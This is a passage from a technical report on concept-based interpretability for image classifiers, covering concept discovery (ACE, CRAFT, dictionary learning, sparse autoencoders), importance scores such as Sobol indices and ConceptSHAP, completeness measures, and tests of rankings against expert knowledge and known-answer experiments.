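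ACE can also return the same concept several times. For one class, it found wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three separate concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network treats these surfaces differently or the clusters should be merged. ACE also assigns each segment to exactly one cluster, so a patch showing both fur and grass counts as one or the other.

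### Discovering concepts that add up

CRAFT allows a piece of an image to contain several concepts in different amounts. Fel and colleagues start with the images that the classifier assigns to a class, whatever their true label, because its mistakes also help explain how it works. They use rectangular crops instead of segments, which leaves no empty space to fill with grey. Modern networks are also often trained on crops.

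The activations of all the crops form a table **A** with one row per crop. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) looks for two smaller tables, with no negative entries, whose product comes as close as possible to the original:

**A** ≈ **UW**ᵀ.

The columns of **W** are the concept vectors, and each row of **U** lists how much of each concept a crop contains. If the concept vectors are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), a crop with activations (4, 3, 3) contains two units of the first concept and one of the second. Because neither matrix has negative entries, one concept can't cancel another, which favours concepts that behave like parts of a whole. For the class "chain saw", the concepts appeared to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

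To rank the concepts, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each one by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the network and records the output. It repeats this many times. A concept's total Sobol index is

(average variance from changing this concept while the others stay fixed) / (total variance of the output).

If the rest of the network is linear and three concepts add 6, 3 and 2 to a logit, their indices are proportional to the squares of these numbers, which gives 0.73, 0.18 and 0.08. Squaring exaggerates the top concept's lead and hides whether it raises or lowers the logit, since a concept that lowered the logit by 6 would also get 0.73.

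Sobol indices have an advantage when concepts interact. If the output depends on the product of two concepts, so neither has an effect without the other, each gets an index of 4/7, or 0.57. The two indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the whole interaction. Fel and colleagues also argue that the gradients used to compute TCAV scores become noisier the further a layer is from the output.

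Late layers can also blend several concepts into one, because the network merges the activations of images from the same class to separate the classes. CRAFT therefore lets the analyst split an unclear concept into sub-concepts, by taking the 10% of crops with the most of that concept and factorising their activations at an earlier layer. The analyst can repeat these steps at still earlier layers, and so doesn't have to use one layer for every concept.

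### Discovery as dictionary learning, ranking as attribution

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that these discovery methods solve the same problem, called dictionary learning, under different constraints. They all look for concept vectors **V** and amounts **U** that minimise the sum of squared differences between **A** and **UV**ᵀ. K-means, used in ACE, allows only one concept per piece of an image. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concept vectors to be at right angles and allows negative amounts. NMF, used in CRAFT and an earlier method called ICE, does not allow negative numbers.

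The paper compares the three on the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes:

| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Share of amounts equal to zero | Instability between sets of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

A theorem guarantees that PCA has the smallest reconstruction error, but PCA uses every concept for every image and finds rather different concepts in different subsets of the data. It also describes only what varies, so it can miss a dog's head if every photograph shows one. K-means finds similar concepts across subsets but reconstructs the activations poorly. Fel and colleagues prefer NMF as a compromise.

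A concept can help to reconstruct the activations without mattering for the prediction, so ranking the concepts is a separate step. For example, grass may account for much of a network's response to a photograph of a St Bernard without affecting the logit for "St Bernard". In the paper's framework, the remaining layers take the amounts **u** of the concepts in an image as input, so any method that scores pixels for a heat map can score concepts instead. TCAV uses the gradient with respect to each amount, and CRAFT uses Sobol indices. The researchers derive seven more scores, including occlusion, which sets one amount to zero and measures the fall in the output.

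These scores apply to single images. To describe a class, the paper counts how often each concept ranks first (its prevalence) and how often the network classifies those images correctly (its reliability). The texture of the peel was the top concept in 90% of lemon images. "A pile of round, yellow objects" was the top concept in others, but the network classified only 40% of these correctly. The ranking also helped to explain why the network mistook an orange for a lemon, since the peel texture was the top concept in that image.

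### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes concepts one at a time, most important first, and records the output after each removal. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly. An insertion test starts with no concepts and adds them in the same order, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly.

Suppose three concepts contribute 5, 3 and 2 to a logit of 10. Removing them from largest to smallest takes the logit from 10 to 5, 2 and then 0, while the opposite order takes it from 10 to 8, 5 and then 0. The two curves have average heights of 4 and 6, so the first ranking is better.

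Ghorbani and colleagues ran such tests on 1,000 images by adding and removing segments. The five most important concepts alone recovered about 80% of the original accuracy, and removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had got right. Adding or removing concepts in random order had less effect. CRAFT's developers removed concepts from the activations instead of the pixels. On more than 100,000 images, the output changed faster when they followed the Sobol ranking than with TCAV scores.

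Fel and colleagues prove that, for the last hidden layer, occlusion, integrated gradients, gradient times input and RISE, which applies random masks, all give the best possible deletion and insertion curves. This is because each logit is a sum of the concepts' contributions at that layer. A concept present in the amount *u* contributes *u* times its effect per unit, and removing it lowers the logit by exactly that amount, regardless of which concepts have already been removed. Removing the largest contributions first therefore makes the logit fall fastest.

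The gradient alone doesn't have this guarantee because it ignores how much of the concept is present. If concept A adds 4 to the logit per unit and is present at 0.5, while concept B adds 1 per unit and is present at 5, the gradient ranks A first even though A contributes 2 and B contributes 5. Sobol indices can fail because they ignore whether a contribution is positive or negative. With contributions of 5, 3 and −4, they rank the −4 second, although removing that concept raises the logit.

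"Optimal" is a strong word for this result, because the importance scores that do best on the test at the last layer calculate the same quantity that the test measures. The theorem does settle how to rank a given set of concept vectors in this case, but it would apply equally to a meaningless set.

### Edited images that resemble no real ones

Deletion tests have a more general weakness. Covering a car's wheel with a grey patch creates a kind of image that may not have been in the network's training data, so a fall in the logit may be due to the missing wheel or to the patch. The same doubt applies to ACE's discovery step, which feeds the network isolated segments surrounded by grey.

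Editing activations avoids putting a patch on the image, though the resulting activations can still be unrealistic. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of edit in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*. They used networks that measure image similarity, but the edits are the same as for a classifier. Each test image was a collage of four small photographs. They either replaced one photograph with black, grey, white, an average, random pixels or a heavy blur, or subtracted the matching concept from the collage's activations. They then measured how far the resulting activations were from those of real collages.

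Editing activations gave a lower distance than editing pixels in all six networks tested. For a ResNet-50, the distance was 0.86 after editing activations and between 1.26 and 2.08 after editing pixels. For DINOv2, a vision transformer, it was 0.65 compared with 1.06 to 1.71. On photographs of clothing, however, this advantage appeared only with about 200 concepts or more. With fewer concepts, each one covers more, and removing it does more damage.

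These comparisons show only which edit does less harm, so both may still do some. Setting "wheel" to zero while "car" stays high may produce activations that no photograph could produce. Many layers never output negative numbers, but a sum of PCA components can be negative, which gives the layers above inputs of a kind they have never received before.

### Explaining a reconstruction instead of the classifier

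Scores based on reconstructed activations describe the predictions made from those activations, which can differ from the classifier's real predictions even when the reconstruction error is small. Suppose an image has the activations (10, 1) and a class has the weights (0, 5), which gives a logit of 5. A reconstruction of (10, 0) misses only a small part of the activations, but it lowers the logit to 0, so any ranking of the concepts would be based on a logit of 0 instead of 5.

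Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, put a limit on this error. For a logit that is a weighted sum of activations,

typical error in the logit ≤ length of the weight vector × typical reconstruction error,

where "typical" means the square root of the average squared error. A weight vector of length 2 and a reconstruction error of 0.5 allow the logit to be off by at most 1. On a ResNet-50, the actual error was only about a quarter of this limit. Most of what the reconstruction missed lay in directions to which the final layer is insensitive, so the (10, 1) example is worse than what happened in practice.

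They also show that if the rest of the network is linear, adding a concept to an empty image representation, removing it from the full one and multiplying its amount by the gradient all give the same contribution. The contributions then sum exactly to the reconstructed logit, once the constant is included, but not to a probability, because turning logits into probabilities isn't linear. The guarantees are much weaker when the step that rebuilds the activations is nonlinear. In that case the error limit still held, but it was 100 to 1,000 times larger than the actual error.

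Multidimensional Concept Discovery (MCD, 2023) avoids the error by keeping everything that the concepts leave out. It represents each concept by several directions instead of one and treats the remaining directions as a residual, so the parts always add up to the original activations. HU-MCD (2025) builds on MCD and aims to make its concepts easier for people to understand. However, as in Interpretable Basis Decomposition, the sum is exact only because it includes an unnamed residual.

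FACE (2025), another form of dictionary learning, bounds how far predictions based on the concepts can disagree with the original ones. This is closer to what matters in the (10, 1) example, where the reconstruction was accurate except in the one direction that affected the class. Kůr and colleagues caution that all such guarantees concern outputs, and that whether a concept has a meaning must be evaluated separately.

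### Completeness

A list of highly ranked concepts can still omit much of what a classifier uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a measure of how much a list covers:

completeness = (accuracy from the concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the classifier − chance).

If accuracy is 0.90 for the full classifier, 0.80 using only the concept scores, and 0.10 by guessing, then completeness is (0.80 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.875.

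To find the accuracy from the concept scores, the researchers first compute the scores by measuring how closely the activations of each part of an image align with each concept vector and setting weak alignments to zero. They then train a small network to turn the scores back into activations, which they pass through the remaining layers of the original classifier. Because they keep those layers, the measure depends on the classifier, whereas a bottleneck model learns a new final step.

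Completeness is a property of a set of concepts, and leaving out one concept can reduce it to 0. In the earlier example, where only stripes and ground together determine the answer "zebra", stripes alone have a completeness of 0 and the two together have a completeness of 1. Yeh and colleagues use a similar example and point out that a set of concepts with high TCAV scores may be far from sufficient.

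One weakness of the completeness score is that it compares predictions with the true labels, not with the classifier's answers. If the classifier and the concept-based version are each wrong on 10% of the images, but on different ones, completeness is 1 even though they disagree on 20% of the images. Kůr and colleagues avoid this by measuring how well the concepts can recover the classifier's own outputs.

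The other weakness is that the small network can use any information in the scores, whether or not the concepts mean anything. Schmalwasser and colleagues found with bottleneck models that random mixtures of activations can preserve nearly all the information needed for a prediction. Yeh and colleagues' discovery method therefore looks for complete vectors that are also very close to their nearest image patches and point in different directions from each other.

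The researchers applied the method to an Inception-V3 network that recognised 50 kinds of animal with an accuracy of 0.9. They started with 70 concepts and had 53 left after removing near-duplicates. All the classes share one set of concepts, so a concept can matter for several of them. For example, a grass texture was important for squirrel, rabbit and bobcat. Searching each class separately might have produced three seemingly unrelated findings.

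### Dividing completeness between concepts

ConceptSHAP, from the same paper, ranks concepts by their share of the total completeness. It uses Shapley values, the averaging over all possible orders that also applies to mutual information. For a concept *c* in a vocabulary of *m* concepts, the score is

Σ [ |*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*! ] × [ η(*S* with *c*) − η(*S*) ],

where η is completeness and the sum runs over every set *S* of the other concepts. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the concepts in *S* come before *c* in a random order, and the second is what *c* then adds.

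Suppose "pillow" and "cushion" each give a completeness of 0.6, whether alone or together. Whichever is added first contributes 0.6 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a ConceptSHAP score of (0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.3. If a third concept, "window", always adds 0.4, it gets 0.4 and ranks first, although either of the other two would be more useful on its own. With three interchangeable concepts, like ACE's ocean surfaces, each would get 0.2. A low ConceptSHAP score may mean that a concept is unimportant or that it has duplicates.

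Concepts that work only in combination score higher here than in most rankings. Stripes and ground, for example, each contribute 0 when added first and 1 when added second, so each gets the average, 0.5.

The scores add up to the total completeness, interchangeable concepts get equal scores, and a concept that never adds anything gets zero. Shapley values are the only scores that have these properties and also combine consistently when completeness is a weighted sum, such as an average over classes. This last property allows a separate ranking for each class. The 53 animal concepts have about 9 quadrillion subsets, so a practical calculation can only approximate the formula.

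ConceptSHAP and occlusion can give different results without either being wrong. Occlusion measures what one concept adds to a logit when all the others are present. If two concepts are interchangeable and either one is enough for the rest of the network, occlusion can score both near zero. ConceptSHAP splits the credit between them, and it bases that credit on accuracy over many images rather than on the size of a logit.

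### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders extend dictionary learning to larger vocabularies. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that turns an image's activations into a long list of concept amounts, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the activations by adding up the concept vectors in those amounts. The Top-K version keeps only a fixed number of the largest amounts and sets the rest to zero. The vocabulary may contain more concepts than the layer has activations, which works as long as few concepts occur together. A trained autoencoder computes the amounts directly, whereas NMF solves a new fitting problem for each image.

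The ranking step is the same as before. In Kůr and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50's last layer, the contributions from a sparse autoencoder added up to the reconstructed logit, as they did for PCA, k-means and NMF. The researchers also cite SAEBench, an evaluation of sparse autoencoders for language models, which found that better scores on the usual technical measures did not necessarily make the features more useful for interpretation.

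Roberts and colleagues tested whether the concepts found by sparse autoencoders correspond to what is in the picture. They took two collages, each containing a concept the other lacked, and swapped those concepts by subtracting and adding their vectors. If the vectors had captured the photographs perfectly, the edited pair would have been as similar as the original pair. The median difference was within 10% for one measure of similarity and nearly always within 10% for another. The conditions were favourable because each category was represented by a single photograph, so the autoencoder didn't have to recognise different dogs as the same concept.

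Stability is also a concern for these larger dictionaries, and it is the stated aim of *Archetypal SAE* (2025), a method for large vision models. Each dictionary is also limited to the network it was trained on. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that existing methods of this kind do not find concepts shared across models. If concept 12 ranks highly for two classifiers, the matching number doesn't show whether they rely on the same thing.

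### Somebody still has to name the concepts

Discovery methods return vectors without names, so the analyst looks at the crops or segments that contain the most of a concept and decides what they have in common. In Ghorbani and colleagues' tests, 30 people described discovered concepts in one word, and on average 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one set of segments, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The importance score would be the same under either name, but the names amount to different claims about the classifier, because a network that relies on faces should ignore a person seen from behind.

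Names based on the top examples have the same risks as names for single units. Another object may recur in those examples, and a vision-language model would add its own associations.

Interpretable Basis Decomposition avoids this step because its concepts are labeled from the start, but it left about two thirds of a scene classifier's explanation in the residual. Discovered concepts can account for more of the activations, but fewer of them have a meaning anyone can be sure of. In the extreme case Yeh and colleagues describe, completeness is very high but the concepts make no sense to people. The network may then be basing its decisions on features that are hard to put into words.

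## Comparing rankings with common sense and expert knowledge

People most often judge a concept ranking by whether it looks right. Papers that introduce a method usually show a few rankings for familiar classes, such as zebras or bedrooms, which readers can compare with what they already know. For medical images, a doctor makes the comparison.

### Rankings that matched expectations

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception-V3, two networks trained on ImageNet. "Red" mattered for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. These scores were relative, so the zebra result means that stripes mattered more than dots or zigzags did.

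The researchers also used their expectations to judge TCAV's significance test. They counted it a success that "dotted" failed the test and that "striped" ranked first for "zebra" in every result that passed. This assumes that the network relies on stripes, which is what the ranking was supposed to show.

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) got similarly sensible results in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* after altering a network to make its concepts easier to measure. They replaced one of its normalisation layers with a module that rescales the activations so that the axes have equal spread and are uncorrelated. The module then rotates the space so that examples of each named concept, which were objects cropped from labelled photographs, score as high as possible on their own axis. After one more pass through the training data, the altered networks recognised the scenes in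 Places365 about as well as before. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 53.9%.

With one axis per concept, the importance score is simple. The researchers shuffle the values on one axis among the test images, so that an airfield photograph might get the "airplane" value of a kitchen, and leave the other axes alone. The score is

(loss after shuffling) / (loss before shuffling),

where the loss is a number that grows as the network gives the right answer a lower probability. If shuffling raises the loss for "airfield" from 0.30 to 0.45, the score is 1.5. A concept that makes no difference to the class scores 1. Because the score is a ratio, it also depends on how well the network did to begin with. Adding 0.1 to the loss gives a score of 2 if the loss was 0.1, but only 1.1 if it was 1.0.

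"Airplane" scored much higher for "airfield" than unrelated concepts did, and close to 1 for "bedroom". As with switching off units, this is good evidence that the network uses the axis but weaker evidence that the axis represents only airplanes. The scores would look much the same if the axis partly measured open sky, which airfields have and bedrooms mostly lack. Chen and colleagues found that a photograph of a sunset ranked higher on the "airplane" axis in later layers, and they suggest that the network may use sky to detect airplanes. They also chose scene classes that each had an obvious match among the concepts, such as "bed" for "bedroom" and "book" for "library", so the rankings were unlikely to be surprising.

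### Rankings that surprised people

TCAV also linked ping-pong balls to a particular race and aprons to the concept "female", although neither network had been trained to recognise race or gender. Kim and colleagues write that these results confirmed their suspicions, and an earlier study had already described the link between ping-pong balls and race without measuring it. The race concept had a stronger effect in layers close to the output, whereas texture affected "zebra" in earlier layers.

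The most important concept for "dumbbell" was "arms". This too agreed with earlier work, in which a picture generated to activate a dumbbell neuron showed an arm holding the dumbbell. Since two quite different methods found the same odd concept, a fault in one of them is less likely to explain it.

Ghorbani and colleagues report both intuitive and surprising results from ACE. Lava was important for "volcano", but players' jerseys ranked above the ball for "basketball", and lights ranked above seats for "carousel". Lights may be the better clue to a carousel because many other things have seats.

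Ramaswamy and colleagues' formula for "bedroom" has several oddities among its 37 concepts. A blind adds 0.7 but a curtain subtracts 0.3. A box adds 0.5, and a television subtracts 0.9 even though plenty of bedrooms have one. The strangest term is the +1.3 for sky, which one would expect to count against "bedroom" because it appears far more often in outdoor scenes. The obvious explanation is that sky is visible through bedroom windows, but the formula adds this 1.3 on top of a separate term for windowpanes (+0.8).

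Ramaswamy and colleagues also fitted formulas for "bedroom" to two other sets of photographs. Bed had the largest coefficient in both, but sky was not among the top five in either. This suggests that sky's coefficient of +1.3 reflects the photographs more than the classifier.

### A doctor's criteria

Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on a network that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage). Doctors assign a grade by looking for signs such as microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and different signs are prominent at different grades. The researchers discussed the results with one medical expert.

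For grade 4, the ranking agreed with medical practice. The signs doctors associate with this grade had high TCAV scores, and a sign they don't use for it had a low score. For grade 1, microaneurysms scored high, as they should, but so did a sign the paper abbreviates as HMA, which is more typical of grade 2.

The network often graded mild cases as moderate, a known fault that seemed to fit this result. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight for grade 1. However, a high score for grade 1 means that more HMA would raise the grade 1 logit, which on its own would make the answer "grade 2" less likely. HMA could explain the error only if it raised the grade 2 logit by more. In that case, reducing its weight for grade 1 alone could make the error more common. The disagreement with the doctor was worth investigating, but the score for a single grade wasn't enough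 to explain the error.

### Comparing rankings with pathology textbooks

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining stained tissue under a microscope, and for many tumours they agree on what to look for. In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) used this knowledge to test rankings on a larger scale. They trained classifiers for seven tasks in six organs and ranked 989 concepts taken from the captions of teaching videos. A language model then turned each ranking into a short description of what distinguishes a class, and an automatic judge compared the description with a reference that pathologists had approved.

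The comparison gives an F1 score, which is high only if the generated description is mostly correct and covers most of the reference. On a sample of the descriptions, the automatic scores correlated closely (0.87) with a pathologist's scores.

| How the concepts were chosen | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.09 |
| By similarity between each small piece of the slide and every concept | 0.11 |
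| The same, keeping the 25 most similar concepts per piece | 0.31 |
| By splitting each piece into a sum of a few concepts | 0.47 |
| By splitting a weighted average of the whole slide into a sum of a few concepts | 0.50 |

The random row is useful because it shows how much agreement arises by chance, which most comparisons with expectation don't measure. For one type of breast cancer, random concepts scored 0.23, slightly more than the 0.20 for similarity to every concept. Across all classes, the difference between these two methods could be due to chance.

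A ranking can score low and still describe its classifier accurately. In the version based on similarity, the classifier makes its prediction partly from the concept scores. Lazard and colleagues think that many unrelated concepts scored high together and that the classifier could use them without relying on the right ones. If so, the ranking accurately described a classifier that used badly measured concepts. Splitting pieces of tissue into a few concepts measured individual concepts less accurately on typical pieces, even though the final descriptions were much closer to the textbook.

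Agreement among experts does not necessarily show anything about the model. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), four pathologists labelled real tissue images and images generated to show what a network had learned. The paper treats their agreement as a sign that people interpret the images consistently, and explicitly states that it does not validate the model.

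### Turning expectation into a measurement

*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* scores a model's concept weights against human labels instead of relying on a reader's impression. It uses about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species, with human labels for 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The model is a post-hoc concept bottleneck built on a ResNet-18, so each attribute has one weight for every species. For each attribute, the benchmark compares these 200 weights with 200 human values that record the extent to which each species has the attribute.

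The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists are proportional and −1 if they are exactly opposite. According to the paper, meaningful weights should score close to 1, but the scores were spread widely between −1 and 1, and a noticeable number were negative. For example, "black eye colour" scored −0.63. The same comparison for whole species gave scores close to 0 for the spotted catbird and the pelagic cormorant.

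Some of these low scores may be harmless. Suppose three species all have black eyes, so the human values are 1, 1 and 1. If the weights for "black eye colour" are −3, −1 and −2, the cosine similarity is −0.93. Adding 3 to each weight gives 0, 2 and 1, which raises the similarity to 0.77. The model's predictions stay the same, because adding an equal amount to every class's logit doesn't change the probabilities. The score is therefore a poor guide to how the model tells species apart when nearly all of them share the attribute.

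Two further tests in the same paper are harder to explain away. One checks whether the attribute that contributed most to the prediction for a single photograph is present in it. It was present for only 55% of correctly classified birds and 49% of all test birds. For a black-throated American redstart, the top five attributes included both "white throat" and "black throat". Part of the shortfall may come from attributes that contribute by being absent, since a negative weight multiplied by a negative concept score adds to the logit.

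The other test checks whether the model finds the attribute in the right place. The researchers took the region where the top attribute was most active and checked whether it contained the marked centre of the relevant body part:

| Size of the region | Region contains the body part | Expected if the region were placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| One twelfth of the image | 13% | 8% |
| A quarter of the image | 33% | 25% |
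| Half of the image | 59% | 50% |

The last column is the region's share of the image, so it is only a rough guide. Still, the model did little better than chance. For one bird, the region for "blue crown" was around the leg.

In a bottleneck model the weights determine the prediction, so these failures mainly cast doubt on the concept names. A score called "blue crown" may measure something else about blue-crowned birds. The paper traces the failures to natural correlations between attributes, and describes its tests as sanity checks rather than measures of how useful an explanation is.

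### Expected or surprising, faithful or not

A ranking may be expected or surprising, and it may or may not be faithful to the classifier. The two zebra classifiers from the beginning of this report, one using only stripes and the other only savannah, illustrate all four combinations.

| | Faithful | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | The classifier uses stripes, and stripes rank first | The classifier uses savannah, but stripes rank first |
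| **Surprising** | The classifier uses savannah, and savannah ranks first | The classifier uses stripes, but savannah ranks first |

Someone who reads the ranking can tell whether it makes sense to them, but not whether it reflects what the classifier uses. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for medical images in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. They use "causal validity" for whether changing a highlighted feature changes the prediction, and "causability" for whether the explanation makes sense to an expert. An explanation can have either without the other. They warn researchers against judging methods by whether the result looks reasonable. Few of the more than 100 studies they surveyed tested together an explanation's effect on the model, its concepts and its consistency across hospitals.

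A ranking that matches a user's expectations but is not faithful to the classifier is the worst kind for the user, who has no reason to check it. This can easily happen, since the concepts people expect are often ones that usually occur with the class, and a method based on association ranks those high.

Agreement with common sense may be only weak evidence that a ranking is faithful. Suppose, in a hypothetical set of 200 rankings, 100 are faithful, and 80 of those look right because classifiers often do use sensible concepts. The other 100 come from a method that returns whatever usually occurs with the class, and 70 of those look right too. A ranking that looks right then has a probability of 80/150, or 53%, of being faithful, which is hardly better than the 50% before anyone looked at it.

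If the unfaithful rankings were random lists instead, and only 5 of them looked right, the probability would be 80/85, or 94%. Agreement is therefore good evidence that a method isn't producing nonsense, and the comparison with random concepts in Lazard and colleagues' study supports that conclusion. But agreement is poor evidence that the method has found the concepts the classifier uses rather than concepts that tend to appear with them.

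Ramaswamy and colleagues report a ranking that looks right but may not be. In one experiment, the concepts for "bathroom" were toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. But when the researchers trained simple models to recognise each of these from a network's features, all five were harder to recognise than a bathroom. If the classifier recognised bathrooms by first finding the toilet and the shower, one would expect those objects to be easier to recognise than the room. The test used features from a different network, trained on ImageNet, so it casts doubt on the explanation but does not refute it.

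Unimportant concepts can be more informative than important ones. For example, ACE's low score for asphalt shows that the method wasn't simply returning whatever is common in photographs of police vans. The score could still reflect another kind of association, because other vehicles also stand on asphalt, and a method that selected what distinguishes police vans from other classes would also rank asphalt low.

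### What can cause a surprise

The classifier may really use a concept that seems surprising. The jerseys are the best-supported example, because the evidence comes from both the count of jerseys in the training images and the collage test. Either result alone would have been weaker evidence, because the count describes only the photographs and a collage is unlike anything in the training data.

The images used for the explanation may also be responsible for a surprising ranking, which seems the most likely reason for the sky in the bedroom. With TCAV, the examples that define a concept can be biased too. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of neckties by their direction for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing neckties. This suggests that the direction captures the intended concept, but it could also contain something else, such as a style of photography. The same uncertainty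 applies to "female" and "apron". One could test this by editing the photographs so that a man wears the apron and measuring how much the logit falls.

Finally, the method itself may produce a wrong ranking. Chen and colleagues found that examples of different concepts often point in almost the same direction in an ordinary network. They divided the similarity between concepts by the similarity within them, so a value of 1 means no separation. The average was 0.94 in an ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.35 after whitening. If two concepts have almost the same direction, a logit will respond to both in almost the same way, and an irrelevant concept can score nearly as high as the one that matters.

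One method can also be right about one concept and wrong about another. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) compared explanations of medical images based on a segmentation model with ones based on a vision-language model. The segmentation-based explanations were more faithful for lesions in several datasets, while those from the vision-language model were particularly consistent for blood vessels. The paper therefore recommends checking concepts one at a time, and by its reasoning, a ranking that is right about stripes for "zebra" should not be trusted on other concepts for that reason alone.

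### Using surprises as hypotheses

The comparison is still useful because it takes little effort and can suggest experiments that nobody would otherwise have thought of. Ghorbani and colleagues had no reason to count jerseys until jerseys ranked first. The retinopathy result suggests measuring how HMA affects the grade 2 logit, and the bedroom formula suggests replacing the sky in a window with a closed blind.

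People tend to test only the results that bother them. A ranking that puts the word "Police" first for "police van" is as much a hypothesis as one that puts jerseys first for "basketball", and painting over the lettering would test it. When using TCAV, Innani and colleagues recommend including control concepts that should have no effect, which can reveal a faulty method even when its main result looks right. For tests that alter an image, they advise making realistic changes, such as filling a region with neighbouring tissue, rather than blacking it out.

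Lazard and colleagues offer their results as hypotheses. Besides the seven tasks with textbook answers, they published descriptions for 26 tasks in which a classifier predicts a molecular property of a tumour. For most of these, nobody knows what the visible signs are, so a pathologist would have to check whether the described features really are more common in tumours with that property. If they are, that would be a discovery about the disease even if the classifier relies on something else.

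## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Known-answer tests check faithfulness directly. Researchers train a classifier on images in which they control which concepts are useful, confirm which concepts it has learned to use, and then see whether an explanation method identifies the same concepts.

### Photographs with captions

To test TCAV, Kim and colleagues made the captioned photographs that they also used in their heat-map study. The photographs showed zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a word printed at the bottom. In one training set, the word always matched the picture. In the others, each photograph had a fixed chance of getting a random word instead, such as "rabbit" under a cab. The more often this happened, the less a network could gain from the captions. They trained four networks, each with a different amount of this noise.

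A network may not use a reliable cue, so the researchers checked what each network had learned by testing it on photographs without captions. A network that relied on captions should do badly on these. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture at every noise level, even when the caption was always right. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise, which suggests that the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable.

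The TCAV scores showed the same pattern. The researchers computed one direction from photographs of the class and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. The score for the photograph direction was high for cabs at every noise level, and for cucumbers it rose as the noise increased.

The right answer is only approximately known here. Accuracy without captions shows whether the picture is sufficient, but a network might classify uncaptioned pictures well and still follow the caption when the picture and caption conflict. The experiment was also easy in one respect, because the analyst had only two concepts to compare and every network had to use at least one of them. De Santis and colleagues ran another test with a known answer, in which Visual-TCAV did better than TCAV.

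### Signals that the user does not suspect

Someone who checks a real classifier may not know which concept to test. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) simulated this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added one of three signals to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the X-rays of hands, for example, the tag marked the "pre-puberty" class.

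To confirm that a network relied on the signal, the researchers took images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes. They added the signal and measured the fraction of images that moved to the marked class. If adding a tag moved 180 of 200 such X-rays to "pre-puberty", the score would be 0.9. A network with a score above 0.85 counted as relying on the signal, and one with scores below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as normal. This test is better evidence than accuracy without captions because it shows that the signal changes the network's answer.

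The medical concepts for the hand X-rays were the wrist, the two bones of the forearm and three groups of finger joints. When the researchers added the tag or the stripes to this list, TCAV showed that the network relied on them. It did not reliably reveal the blur, even when they tested for it. When the list contained only the medical concepts, a statistical test found no significant difference between the TCAV scores of a network that relied on a signal and those of a normal one. The scores may still have differed, but not clearly enough to warn a user. TCAV tests each concept separately, so its output doesn't show whether the list is missing something.

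Heat maps were also prone to false alarms. They often highlighted the tag even when the network ignored it. TCAV gave fewer false alarms.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a classifier that relied on a planted signal, the median answers were:

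| Explanation | Users not told about possible signals | Users told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had TCAV scores and knew what to look for rejected the classifier.

The study used a different measure for each kind of explanation, which makes the kinds hard to compare. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that works for all of them and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown signals after all.

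An automatic search might also find something the user has not thought of. Adebayo and colleagues expect ACE to find a tag, which forms a separate segment of the image, but not a blur. Spectral Relevance Analysis groups the heat maps of many images to find the different ways a network reaches its answers. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) report that the method struggled with complex features and with datasets with very few exceptions to the planted correlation.

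### Confounding in numbers

Even when the list of candidate concepts includes the one that a classifier uses, confounding can raise the scores of other concepts. Suppose a classifier that relies only on stripes is given images of 100 zebras, 90 of them on savannah, and 100 animals without stripes, 10 of them on savannah. Savannah can then score highly because it usually appears with stripes, even though the classifier does not use it.

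The classifier labels 90% of the photographs with savannah and 10% of those without as "zebra", so the association between savannah and that label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Replacing the background would not change any of the labels, so savannah has a causal effect of 0, while stripes have a causal effect of 1.

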